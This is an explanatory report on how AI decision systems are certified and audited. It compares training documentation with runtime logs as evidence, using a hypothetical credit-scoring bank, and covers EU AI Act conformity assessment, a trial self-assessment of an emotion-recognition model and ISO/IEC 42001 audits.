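# Certifying AI decision systems: evidence from training documentation and from runtime logs

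## What certification is and what counts as evidence

Certification is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets written requirements set in advance. Regulators and buyers have long asked for certification of lifts, electrical goods and aircraft. They now want it for AI systems that make decisions or take actions, such as software that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or drives a car.

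A certificate is based on an audit, in which someone gathers information about the system and compares it with the requirements. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), uses the broader term "assurance" for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though independent providers make up a fairly small part of it. Accountants use "assurance" more strictly, for an engagement that ends in a written conclusion, and they have worked out in some detail what makes evidence good enough to support that conclusion.

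An auditor of an AI system can draw on two main kinds of record. Training documentation describes how people designed, trained and tested the system before anyone used it. Runtime logs are records that the system, or the software around it, writes automatically while it operates. The two help answer different questions, and much of the disagreement about certifying AI is about how far an outsider can rely on each.

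Suppose a bank trains a model on its borrowers' repayment histories and uses it to score new applicants. The software normally approves applicants who score 520 or more and refuses the rest, but a rule sends any score within 20 points of the pass mark to a loan officer, who makes the final decision. The bank could seek a certificate for the scoring system or for the way it manages AI in general, or it could pay an auditor for an opinion on one particular statement.

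### Products, management systems and claims

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 17000. It covers any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, a process, a set of data, an organisation or a claim.

A product certificate covers a specific version of a model for a specific use. If the bank replaces version 3.2 of its model with version 3.3, the certificate for 3.2 does not cover 3.3. ISO/IEC standards address change through surveillance, which means repeating the assessment to keep the certificate valid. The issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

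A management-system certificate covers how an organisation works. The best-known examples in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) are ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. (IAF, an international forum for the bodies that vet certifiers, closed on 1 January 2026 and refers readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation.) At the bank, an auditor would check that there are procedures for approving a new model or investigating a complaint, and that staff follow them. A bank can pass that audit and still run a poor model, because the auditor may never have measured how well any particular model scores people.

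An opinion on a claim is narrower. For example, the bank states that in 2025 a loan officer reviewed every application that scored within 20 points of the pass mark, and an auditor concludes whether the statement is right. The auditor does not assess whether the rule was sensible or the model accurate. ISO/IEC distinguish validation, which checks whether a claim about an intended future use is plausible, from verification, which checks whether a claim about past events is true. A forecast that the model will misjudge no more than 8% of new borrowers needs validation, and the bank would support it mainly with training documentation. The statement about reviews in 2025 needs verification, for which the runtime log is the main evidence.

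The term also depends on who makes the statement. In the glossary, "certification" is done only by third parties, who are independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as users. A maker's statement about its own product is a "declaration", and a consultant who carries out an internal audit under the maker's control still counts as the maker. In everyday and legal usage, "certification" often includes the maker's own formal statement where the law allows one, as the EU's AI Act does for many systems. This broader sense is more useful for comparing regimes, because a maker's declaration can give access to the same market as a third party's certificate, though neither is a legal guarantee.

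Certification can be voluntary or a condition of release, in which case it works as a licence. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said it thought compulsory certification of every AI system was impractical. Some people who submitted comments to the agency strongly supported licences for high-risk foundation models, the large general models on which other products build, while others feared that licences would protect established companies from newcomers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that an audit before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting, which is the basic reason for examining runtime records.

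### What the records contain

Training documentation can range from brief to very detailed. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) collects proposals for what developers should keep. The accounting firm PwC said an auditor would need a description of the algorithm and how it was developed, the training data and how it was processed, test results, and the design of controls for catching bugs and unexpected behaviour. Another commenter, Audit AI, wanted at least enough material to retrain the model, including the settings, the training schedule and the random seed. With that material, an auditor could repeat the training instead of only reading about it.

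PwC's list also covers the period after launch. It includes the data the system uses in operation and the results of any recalibration during the period under audit, so the firm was asking for both kinds of record under one name.

A runtime log may hold three sorts of entry, and a buyer or regulator who asks simply for "logs" may get only one of them:

- **Events.** An application arrived at 14:02, and the software fetched the applicant's file from a credit bureau.
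- **Decisions.** Model version 3.2 gave a score of 512 and recommended refusal.
- **Results of checks.** The review rule compared 512 with the pass mark of 520, found the gap smaller than 20 points, and sent the case to a loan officer.

The check results are the easiest to leave out and often the most interesting to an auditor. Many programs write an entry only when a rule fires, so a missing entry for an application could mean that the rule ran and found nothing, or that someone had switched it off that week. Recording every run of the rule, whether or not it fires, removes that ambiguity. Even then, the log shows only that a case went to the loan officer's queue, so the auditor needs other evidence that the officer read it.

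Training logs are often confused with runtime logs. While a model trains, software automatically records details such as the error after each round and the settings in use. These timestamped records are logs in the ordinary sense, but they belong with the training documentation because they describe how the model was made. Even a complete training log contains nothing about the decisions the model later makes, such as refusing an applicant.

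Training documentation and runtime logs can both disappear. Commenters told NTIA that developers should keep documentation for three or seven years after a system goes out of use. An auditor cannot recreate logs that the bank has already overwritten.

### The tests auditors apply to evidence

The accountants' rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its International Standards on Auditing govern audits of financial statements; ISA 500 covers evidence and ISA 315 (Revised 2019) covers risk assessment. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers other subjects, which can include a company's statement about its AI system. It is still in force, and IAASB (2026) amendments on the use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. All three standards use the same notions of evidence, but the two auditing standards explain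 some of them more fully.

Before considering any evidence, an auditor needs criteria to measure the system against. ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to accept an engagement only if those criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the people who will read the conclusion. "The scoring system is fair" does not meet this standard because two competent auditors could measure fairness differently and reach opposite conclusions. A claim that can meet it is "The refusal rate for applicants over 60 was no more than five percentage points above the rate for everyone else", provided that readers care about that comparison and the bank did not choose it to hide a worse one.

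Relevance is the logical connection between a piece of evidence and the point at issue, and it depends on the direction of testing. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition of ISA 500, gives an example from bookkeeping. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can start by checking the recorded debts. If the suspicion is instead that the company has left debts out, checking the recorded ones won't reveal them, so the auditor has to start with later payments, unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements.

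In ISA 315, occurrence means that the recorded events happened and concern the organisation, and completeness means that every event that belongs in the record is there. To test occurrence at the bank, an auditor might pick 60 refusals from the log and look for the application and refusal letter behind each. All 60 could match even if hundreds of other refusals were never logged. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a source other than the log, ideally a record of the same events kept by a party outside the bank's control. The credit bureau's record would work if it includes every enquiry the bank makes. If the bureau counted 41,000 enquiries and the log held 38,500 decisions, the bank would have to account for the difference, some of which would be applicants who withdrew.

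A gap of that kind weakens other tests too. IAASA explains that when an auditor checks a list of payments for proper authorisation, the result is less reliable if the list is incomplete. The same applies to a test of whether loan officers reviewed the borderline cases. For this reason, the British text, FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of any information they use that the audited organisation produced and, where necessary, to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete.

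The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how it was obtained. IAASA offers some generalisations but cautions that there are important exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent outside sources or when the auditor obtains it directly instead of by asking. Internal evidence is more reliable when the organisation has effective controls over its preparation. Documents are more reliable than oral accounts, and originals are more reliable than copies. A runtime log meets some of these criteria because software writes it at the moment of the decision, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But it is no more independent than the training file, since the bank's own software wrote it and the bank's staff run the server. The auditor may also receive an exported spreadsheet instead of the original log.

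Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures help with one part of this problem, integrity, which means that nobody has changed a record since it was written. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature uses a secret key to mark a file or its hash, so that anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed exactly that content. If the bank lodges a hash of that day's log with an outsider every evening, it cannot change March's logs in June without detection. But the hash would still match if the bank had left out a refusal or written a false entry before lodging it.

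Sufficiency, the last of the tests, is about the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. An auditor of paper files would take a sample, whereas a program can easily check all 38,500 entries in the bank's log. Because this check covers only the applications that reached the log, auditors would be mistaken to treat it as conclusive.

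The IAASB is rewriting ISA 500 with digital records in mind. IAASB (2026) put the proposals out for comment on 5 August, with replies due by 15 December. According to the Australian standard-setter's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas now they only have to consider them. They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter for the task: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it, so a log file handed over by a bank would not yet count. The IAASB aims to have the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). The new rules would apply to periods that begin about 18 months after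 approval, so the existing ISA 500 would stay in force until roughly 2029.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can give a conclusion with reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the bank's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk, does less work, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The IAASB sets no percentage for either level. Limited assurance only has to be "meaningful", meaning that it raises readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential, so two limited-assurance conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work.

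When auditing the bank's log for limited assurance, the auditor considers how the bank produces its statement, identifies where errors are likely, and directs some procedures at those places. These might include interviewing the engineers, comparing monthly totals and following up a strange week in August. If something suggests that the statement may be materially wrong, the auditor must investigate until the doubt is resolved.

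For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the bank's internal controls over the statement, evaluate their design, and confirm through more than interviews that the bank has put them in place. If the auditor plans to rely on those controls, or if no other procedure would be enough, the auditor must also test whether they worked throughout the period. This will often be necessary for the controls over a log that exists only inside the bank's own systems. ISA 315 describes a risk that closely fits the bank, in which someone overrides or disables a software check that flags transactions above a credit limit.

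How much assurance an auditor gives about a claim is separate from how important the claim is. For example, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that the bank's log recorded a model version for every refusal, but a reader would still not know whether the refusals were fair.

### What the lender's two records can show

The table shows how much an auditor could establish from a good training file and how much from a complete, unaltered runtime log, assuming the bank has kept both.

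| Question | Training file | Runtime log |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Sources, dates and exclusions | Nothing |
| How often did the model misjudge borrowers in tests, by age group? | Error rate for each group | Nothing |
| Whom did the system refuse in March? | Nothing | Each refusal, with time and score |
| Which version of the model made each refusal? | Only which version the bank tested | The version in use each time |
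| Did the human-review rule fire when it should have? | The wording of the rule | The result for each application |
| Would the refused applicants have repaid? | Nothing | Nothing |

In the fourth row, the auditor needs both the training file and the log, because the test results in the file apply to the bank's customers only if the version in the log is the one the bank tested.

The last row is harder, and better record-keeping would not fill it. The bank trained and tested its model on people it had lent money to, because only they had the chance to repay or default. Refused applicants leave no repayment history with the bank. The test error therefore describes people who resemble past borrowers, and may not describe the refused applicants listed in the log. Loan officers approved some borderline applicants, but they picked those applicants for a reason, so those loans don't show how other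 applicants would have repaid. To find that out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants below the pass mark and wait, or trace how the people it refused repaid other lenders.

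## The EU AI Act: a technical file before sale and logs in use

The bank's scoring software would come under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These fall into two groups. Annex III to the Act lists the first by use, including credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and biometrics, which in the Act includes software that identifies people by their faces or infers their emotions. The second is AI used as a safety component in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own lending is both provider and deployer.

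The Act requires both training documentation and the capacity to keep runtime logs. Before sale, the provider must show in a technical file that the system meets the requirements, and whoever certifies the system works mainly from that file. The logs become important after sale, when the provider, the deployer or an authority wants to know how the system behaves in use.

No bank has to comply yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities they need.

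A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. The exemption covers the type of system, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2029 without a new assessment. Many of the scoring models banks use in 2028 may therefore lack the technical file the Act describes. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

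### What goes into the file

Under Article 11 (European Commission online edition), a provider must draw up the technical file before the system goes on sale or into service, and must keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and must give authorities and outside assessors enough information to judge this themselves.

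Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain. The bank would begin with its system's purpose, the current version and how that version relates to earlier ones. It would then explain the model's general logic, what the developers designed it to optimise for, what they assumed about the people it scores, and which trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. If they gave up some accuracy to narrow the gap between age groups, the bank would need to record that decision in the file.

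Where relevant, the file must also describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the bank obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. An assessor could learn from this that the model was trained only on people who had received loans. The assessor might not be able to repeat the training, however, because Annex IV requires a general description of the data sets and does not expressly mention the random seed or the training schedule, both of which Audit AI had asked for in its comments to the US government.

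The rules on testing are more exact. The bank must describe its test data and its measures of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and explain why those measures suit the system. It must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it intends to use the system. It must also include its test logs and all its test reports, dated and signed by the person responsible. An authority can question the person who signed a report if it turns out to be false, but a signed report can still describe a weak test.

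The bank also has to describe in the file how people will oversee the system, any changes it has already planned, and how it will monitor performance after launch. For the scoring system, the file would contain the wording of the review rule and the reasons for choosing a margin of 20 points.

Smaller companies can give the same information on a simplified form. The Commission still has to produce this form, and outside assessors will have to accept it. Preparing the file is a considerable task even with guidance. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, takes more than 50 pages to explain what the file should contain and how to keep it.

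### Who examines the file

For every category in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 requires the provider to assess its own system, a procedure known as internal control. Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to assess whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and can put the system on the market.

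The bank could therefore begin scoring applicants before any outsider had read its file. The first outside reader might be an official following up a complaint two years later. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

The provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated for the work, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or has applied common specifications. European standards bodies write harmonised standards to support an EU law, while common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Otherwise, the provider must use a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities intend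 to use the system, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, takes the notified body's place.

Manufacturers of regulated products containing AI follow the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law, with the Act's requirements added. The July 2026 amendments also require an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system. They don't require an outside assessor merely because a product contains high-risk AI. If the product law allows self-assessment against harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements.

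### What a notified body can demand

Annex VII describes the outside assessment of a biometric system. The provider submits the technical file and the documents on its quality management system, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The assessor then has four ways to go beyond the file:

1. It can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data, including remotely, where this is relevant and necessary for its task.
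2. It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It can obtain the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and only on a reasoned request.

Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets also apply to access to the model. These conditions protect the model, which is the provider's most valuable asset, but they mean the assessor must rely on the provider's account for longer. The power to run tests partly makes up for this, because an assessor can often test a system on new faces and count its errors without seeing its parameters. Access to the data also lets the assessor repeat a test and compare the result with the signed report.

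If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions on its validity. If it fails because of its training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system. It can also visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may run further tests on systems it has certified. Annex VII does not mention runtime logs by name. An assessor could ask for some as "further evidence", for example to confirm that the logging function works, but the only logs available before sale may be from trials.

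### What the system must log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or have undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. These purposes all concern the system after approval, so the initial assessment has to establish that the system can log, and usually cannot draw on a history of real decisions.

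The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a watchlist. The logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. They do not have to include the input for searches that found no match. An investigator could use the logs to examine false matches, but would need another source to find out how often the system missed people on the watchlist.

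For a credit-scoring system, the provider has to work out what to log from the three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The guide connects the purposes to ordinary engineering practices, such as identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and detecting drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance. It also suggests giving each data set and training run a unique identifier, so that an engineer can trace a bad decision back to the model's training data.

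At the bank, a sensible log would record the model version, the score, the recommendation and the result of the review rule for every application. Article 12 does not expressly require an entry each time a rule runs, but an authority could argue for one because a rule that has stopped running is the kind of risk the log should reveal. That argument is stronger than the one a provider could make, that recording only the cases in which the rule fired is enough.

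Logs of the software alone may also miss failures in the work that people do with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) describes typical logs as covering inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that these are insufficient for compliance when people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody properly exercises. For example, a loan officer might approve every recommendation after two seconds even though the software is working perfectly.

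This is a persuasive account of what an investigator needs but a less certain reading of the law, because Article 12 expressly requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. A lender that records how long an officer had each file open would do more than the text clearly requires, and would also be collecting data about its own staff.

### How long the records last and who can see them

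Article 18 sets the retention period for the technical file, Article 19 covers logs the provider controls, and Article 26 covers logs the deployer controls.

| Record | Minimum retention | Access for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, quality-management documents, notified body's decisions, declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on sale or into service | The provider keeps them available |
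| Logs under the provider's control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | On a reasoned request |
| Logs under the deployer's control | The same | Through the deployer's duty to cooperate |

The duty to keep a system's original technical file lasts ten years from when the system goes on sale or into service. A system that entered service in January 2028 could therefore still be running in 2039, after the duty had ended. Some of the American proposals would have counted from the system's retirement instead, which better suits systems with long lives.

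The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for lending. A borrower who receives a loan in January may not miss a payment until the following winter, and by then a bank that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the entry for the decision. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which should lead to a longer one. The bank would also have to follow financial services law, because under Articles 19 and 26 financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that law already requires.

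Article 21 gives authorities access to the logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", meaning the provider's control. A vendor that runs the scoring system as an online service may hold all the logs. If the bank runs the system on its own servers, the vendor may have none, and the authority has to request the logs from the bank. An investigator may need logs from both the vendor and the bank to follow a single application.

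Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can also act remotely and obtain documentation and, where necessary, source code. The July amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, which oversees most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain all the data and documents needed for an investigation. Such an order could prevent logs from being deleted after six months if the office learns of a problem in time.

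The AI Office can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. This gives companies a reason not to hand over logs with gaps, but the office would have to discover the gaps before it could impose a fine. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require an outside party to keep a second record of the same events, or require the logs to be hashed or digitally signed. Authorities will have to check in other ways that logs are complete and unaltered, such as by comparing the bank's log with a credit bureau's records.

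### The privacy cost

Logs of decisions about people contain personal data. A credit-scoring log shows who applied for a loan, when, and how risky the bank thought they were. A log from a facial search can include the face itself and the name of the official who checked the match. Details that make a log more useful to an investigator also increase the harm it could do if leaked or misused.

EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. The July amendments restate that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific exceptions. The six-month minimum in the retention articles likewise gives way where data protection law provides otherwise. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a legal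 baseline for an organisation's deletion schedule. That baseline gives a bank a firm reason to keep logs for six months, but the bank needs a further reason to keep them for six years.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is that retention can be limited, and this reply has considerable merit. The bank could keep only a reference number, the model version, the score and the result of the review rule for several years, and delete the applicant's full details much sooner. It could also restrict who may link the reference number to a name. Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's information about the system when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, so they plan such measures for the particular system they use.

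A thin record would show that the review rule fired at a score of 512, but without the inputs an auditor could not check whether 512 was the right score for that applicant. The bank has to decide in advance which claims it will want to prove, and keep the data needed to prove them.

Privacy rules affect the technical file too. To look for bias, providers may sometimes use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that they could not otherwise process. Under the July 2026 amendments, they must delete these data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not let other parties access them. Providers would then keep the signed report on error rates by ethnic group on file for ten years, but not the data used to calculate those rates. The ban on access by others is also hard to reconcile with the notified body's right to see the full test data.

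### Monitoring and changes after approval

The logs are most likely to inform a judgement about compliance under Article 72. The provider must monitor the AI system throughout its lifetime, actively and systematically collecting and analysing performance data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so an assessor can review it before sale, although the results come later.

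The Commission had been due to impose a single template for these monitoring plans. The July amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, two lenders may collect different figures, which would make it harder for an authority to notice that one lender's system performs much worse than the other's.

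Deployers must also monitor their systems. If a deployer has reason to think that its system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. A bank is treated as meeting the general monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in financial services law.

When a system changes, the provider has to decide whether its certificate or declaration still holds. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same user. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on sale or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

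If the bank starts using its credit scores to screen tenants for flats it owns, the intended purpose has changed and the system needs a new assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake on the loan officer's screen does not require one. Retraining the model on the latest loans may require one. The retraining is a substantial modification if it raises the error rate for older applicants enough to affect compliance and the bank had not planned for it.

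The bank can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the original file. It might state that it will retrain the model every quarter on the same categories of data and release the new version only if the error rate stays below 8% for every age group. Article 43 expressly exempts such changes for systems that continue to learn in use. VDE, a German technical association, says the exemption covers any modification the provider determined and documented in advance. This reading also fits the definition, which refers to unplanned changes. The file sets the limits for each change, and the version numbers in the runtime log show when each new model came into use.

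A provider of a certified biometric system must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. A bank using the internal control procedure decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment, and it has an interest in finding that the change was minor.

The definition of substantial modification also leaves out a common cause of failure, which is change in the economy. A recession can make a model less accurate, but it would not trigger a new assessment because the system itself would not have changed. The bank would have to notice the problem through its monitoring, which requires both the logged scores and later repayment records.

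A deployer that substantially modifies a system it has bought becomes its provider and takes on the duty to assess it. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

### The standards that would fill in the detail

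Much of the Act is written in general terms. Annex IV, for instance, calls for measures of accuracy but sets no figure that a credit-scoring model must reach. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them through a joint committee. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, but only once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference.

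EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI. Two drafts deal with logs. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight, while the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only logging. ISO/IEC 24970 describes an information model (a shared structure for log entries) and common capabilities for recording events. It is designed for use alongside a risk management system, so a provider would first identify what could go wrong and then choose which events to log.

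A common structure would help an authority compare logs from different vendors, though not find out whether any of them had left entries out.

Under Article 43, whether a maker of biometric software may assess its own system depends on standards for the requirements on the AI system, such as accuracy and logging. EN 18286 alone would not be enough, because it covers the quality management system, which is a separate duty of the provider. An international standard on logging could give a presumption of conformity only once it had a European version with its reference in the Official Journal.

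### A trial assessment of an emotion-recognition system

In January 2026, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald published *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, which reports their assessment of their own system. The software was part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and a film changes its story in response. Emotion recognition is a biometric use under Annex III. The researchers rebuilt the original software, which its developers no longer maintained, and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six areas, including fairness, reliability, transparency and data protection.

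The documents gathered included the program code, descriptions of the model, the data sets, articles about the installation and a TED talk. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88% of the time. The documentation for the original software reported performance mainly through accuracy figures and tables showing which emotions the model confused.

Further testing showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even split between four emotions would give 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probabilities, was 1.38, almost the maximum for four options. The researchers concluded that the model was too uncertain to be dependable, even though its accuracy had seemed acceptable.

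The original images also came without information on race, gender or age, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups. The team used another program, FairFace, to estimate these characteristics, and found that white faces were heavily overrepresented. They then added a third collection of images, bringing the total to 23,630, and trained a larger model. They also created altered copies of images to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

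| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 45.61% |

The improved model passed the team's minimum accuracy of 60%, and the team concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. That conclusion calls for more caution because the new model may be overconfident. Its average confidence of 78.7% is about ten points higher than its accuracy, although the two figures may not come from the same test images. The old model was underconfident, so an assessor who looked only for higher confidence would see the change as purely an improvement.

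The fairness result is open to a similar objection. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was more than 20 points lower than for younger groups. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people, and accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. That judgement is reasonable for an art show, but the developers were judging their own product. The group figures also depend partly on how accurately FairFace estimated people's characteristics.

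The researchers say that their assessment falls well short of legal conformity. They covered only two of the catalogue's six areas because they lacked time, although others also carried medium risk. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the procedure in the Act. A provider would still need a quality management system, a full technical file, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. It would also have to check that the intended use was legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, would not establish legal conformity either.

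Under Article 43, without harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, the provider of an emotion-recognition system cannot choose internal control and must go to a notified body. The notified body could ask for the image collections and run its own tests on older faces. But all the published figures came from collections of images, so even a complete technical file built on them would not show how often the system misread the people who stood in front of the webcam.

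## Management-system certificates and control reports: what auditors sample

The bank can seek an outside opinion before the AI Act's duties begin. Certification companies already audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports, which give an opinion on the controls at companies that run services for others. Both are voluntary, and companies often obtain them because customers ask. In both, the auditor examines a sample of records, so the result depends on the size of the sample and the list it was drawn from.

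### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), defines an AI management system roughly as the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it provides, develops or uses.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for managing the risks of AI. The bank compares its risk assessment with this list and writes a "statement of applicability" listing the controls it has adopted and explaining why it left out any others. Two certified banks may therefore have adopted different controls, and a customer who sees only their certificates could not tell whether they had.

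Several of the controls call for training documentation. The bank would record the system's requirements and design, how it tested the model, where the data came from and how it was prepared, and what effects the system might have on people. Another control requires event logs at least while the system is in use. The organisation decides whether to keep them at other stages and what they contain, so a bank could satisfy this control without recording each run of the review rule.

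Teleport's *ISO 42001 Evidence*, a guide from a company that sells access-control software, says auditors check whether they can trace access, approvals and activity to a specific person or system. At the bank, an auditor might ask who approved version 3.3 of the model and which engineer put it into use.

The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a bank could pass with an error rate that another bank would have rejected. The certificate is also not a substitute for EN 18286, the quality-management standard written for the AI Act.

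### From document review to recertification

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board, which vets certifiers, reproduces much of both texts in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any records, source code or raw data as confidential. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Otherwise, an auditor may certify the bank without seeing the model's code.

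In stage 1, the certifier reviews the documents that describe the management system and learns enough about the client's risks and policies to plan the rest of the audit. It writes a report and tells the client what further records it may want. By this point an auditor has probably read the bank's review rule but may not have looked at any applications.

Stage 2 normally takes place on site, although the auditors can inspect electronic records remotely. They check whether the management system works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. To do this, they interview staff, watch people work and review records. At the bank, they might pick five model changes from the past year and ask to see the approval for each.

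ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no minimum number of records. Auditors must warn the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces some uncertainty, and they must include a disclaimer about it in their report. A customer who receives only the certificate may not see that disclaimer.

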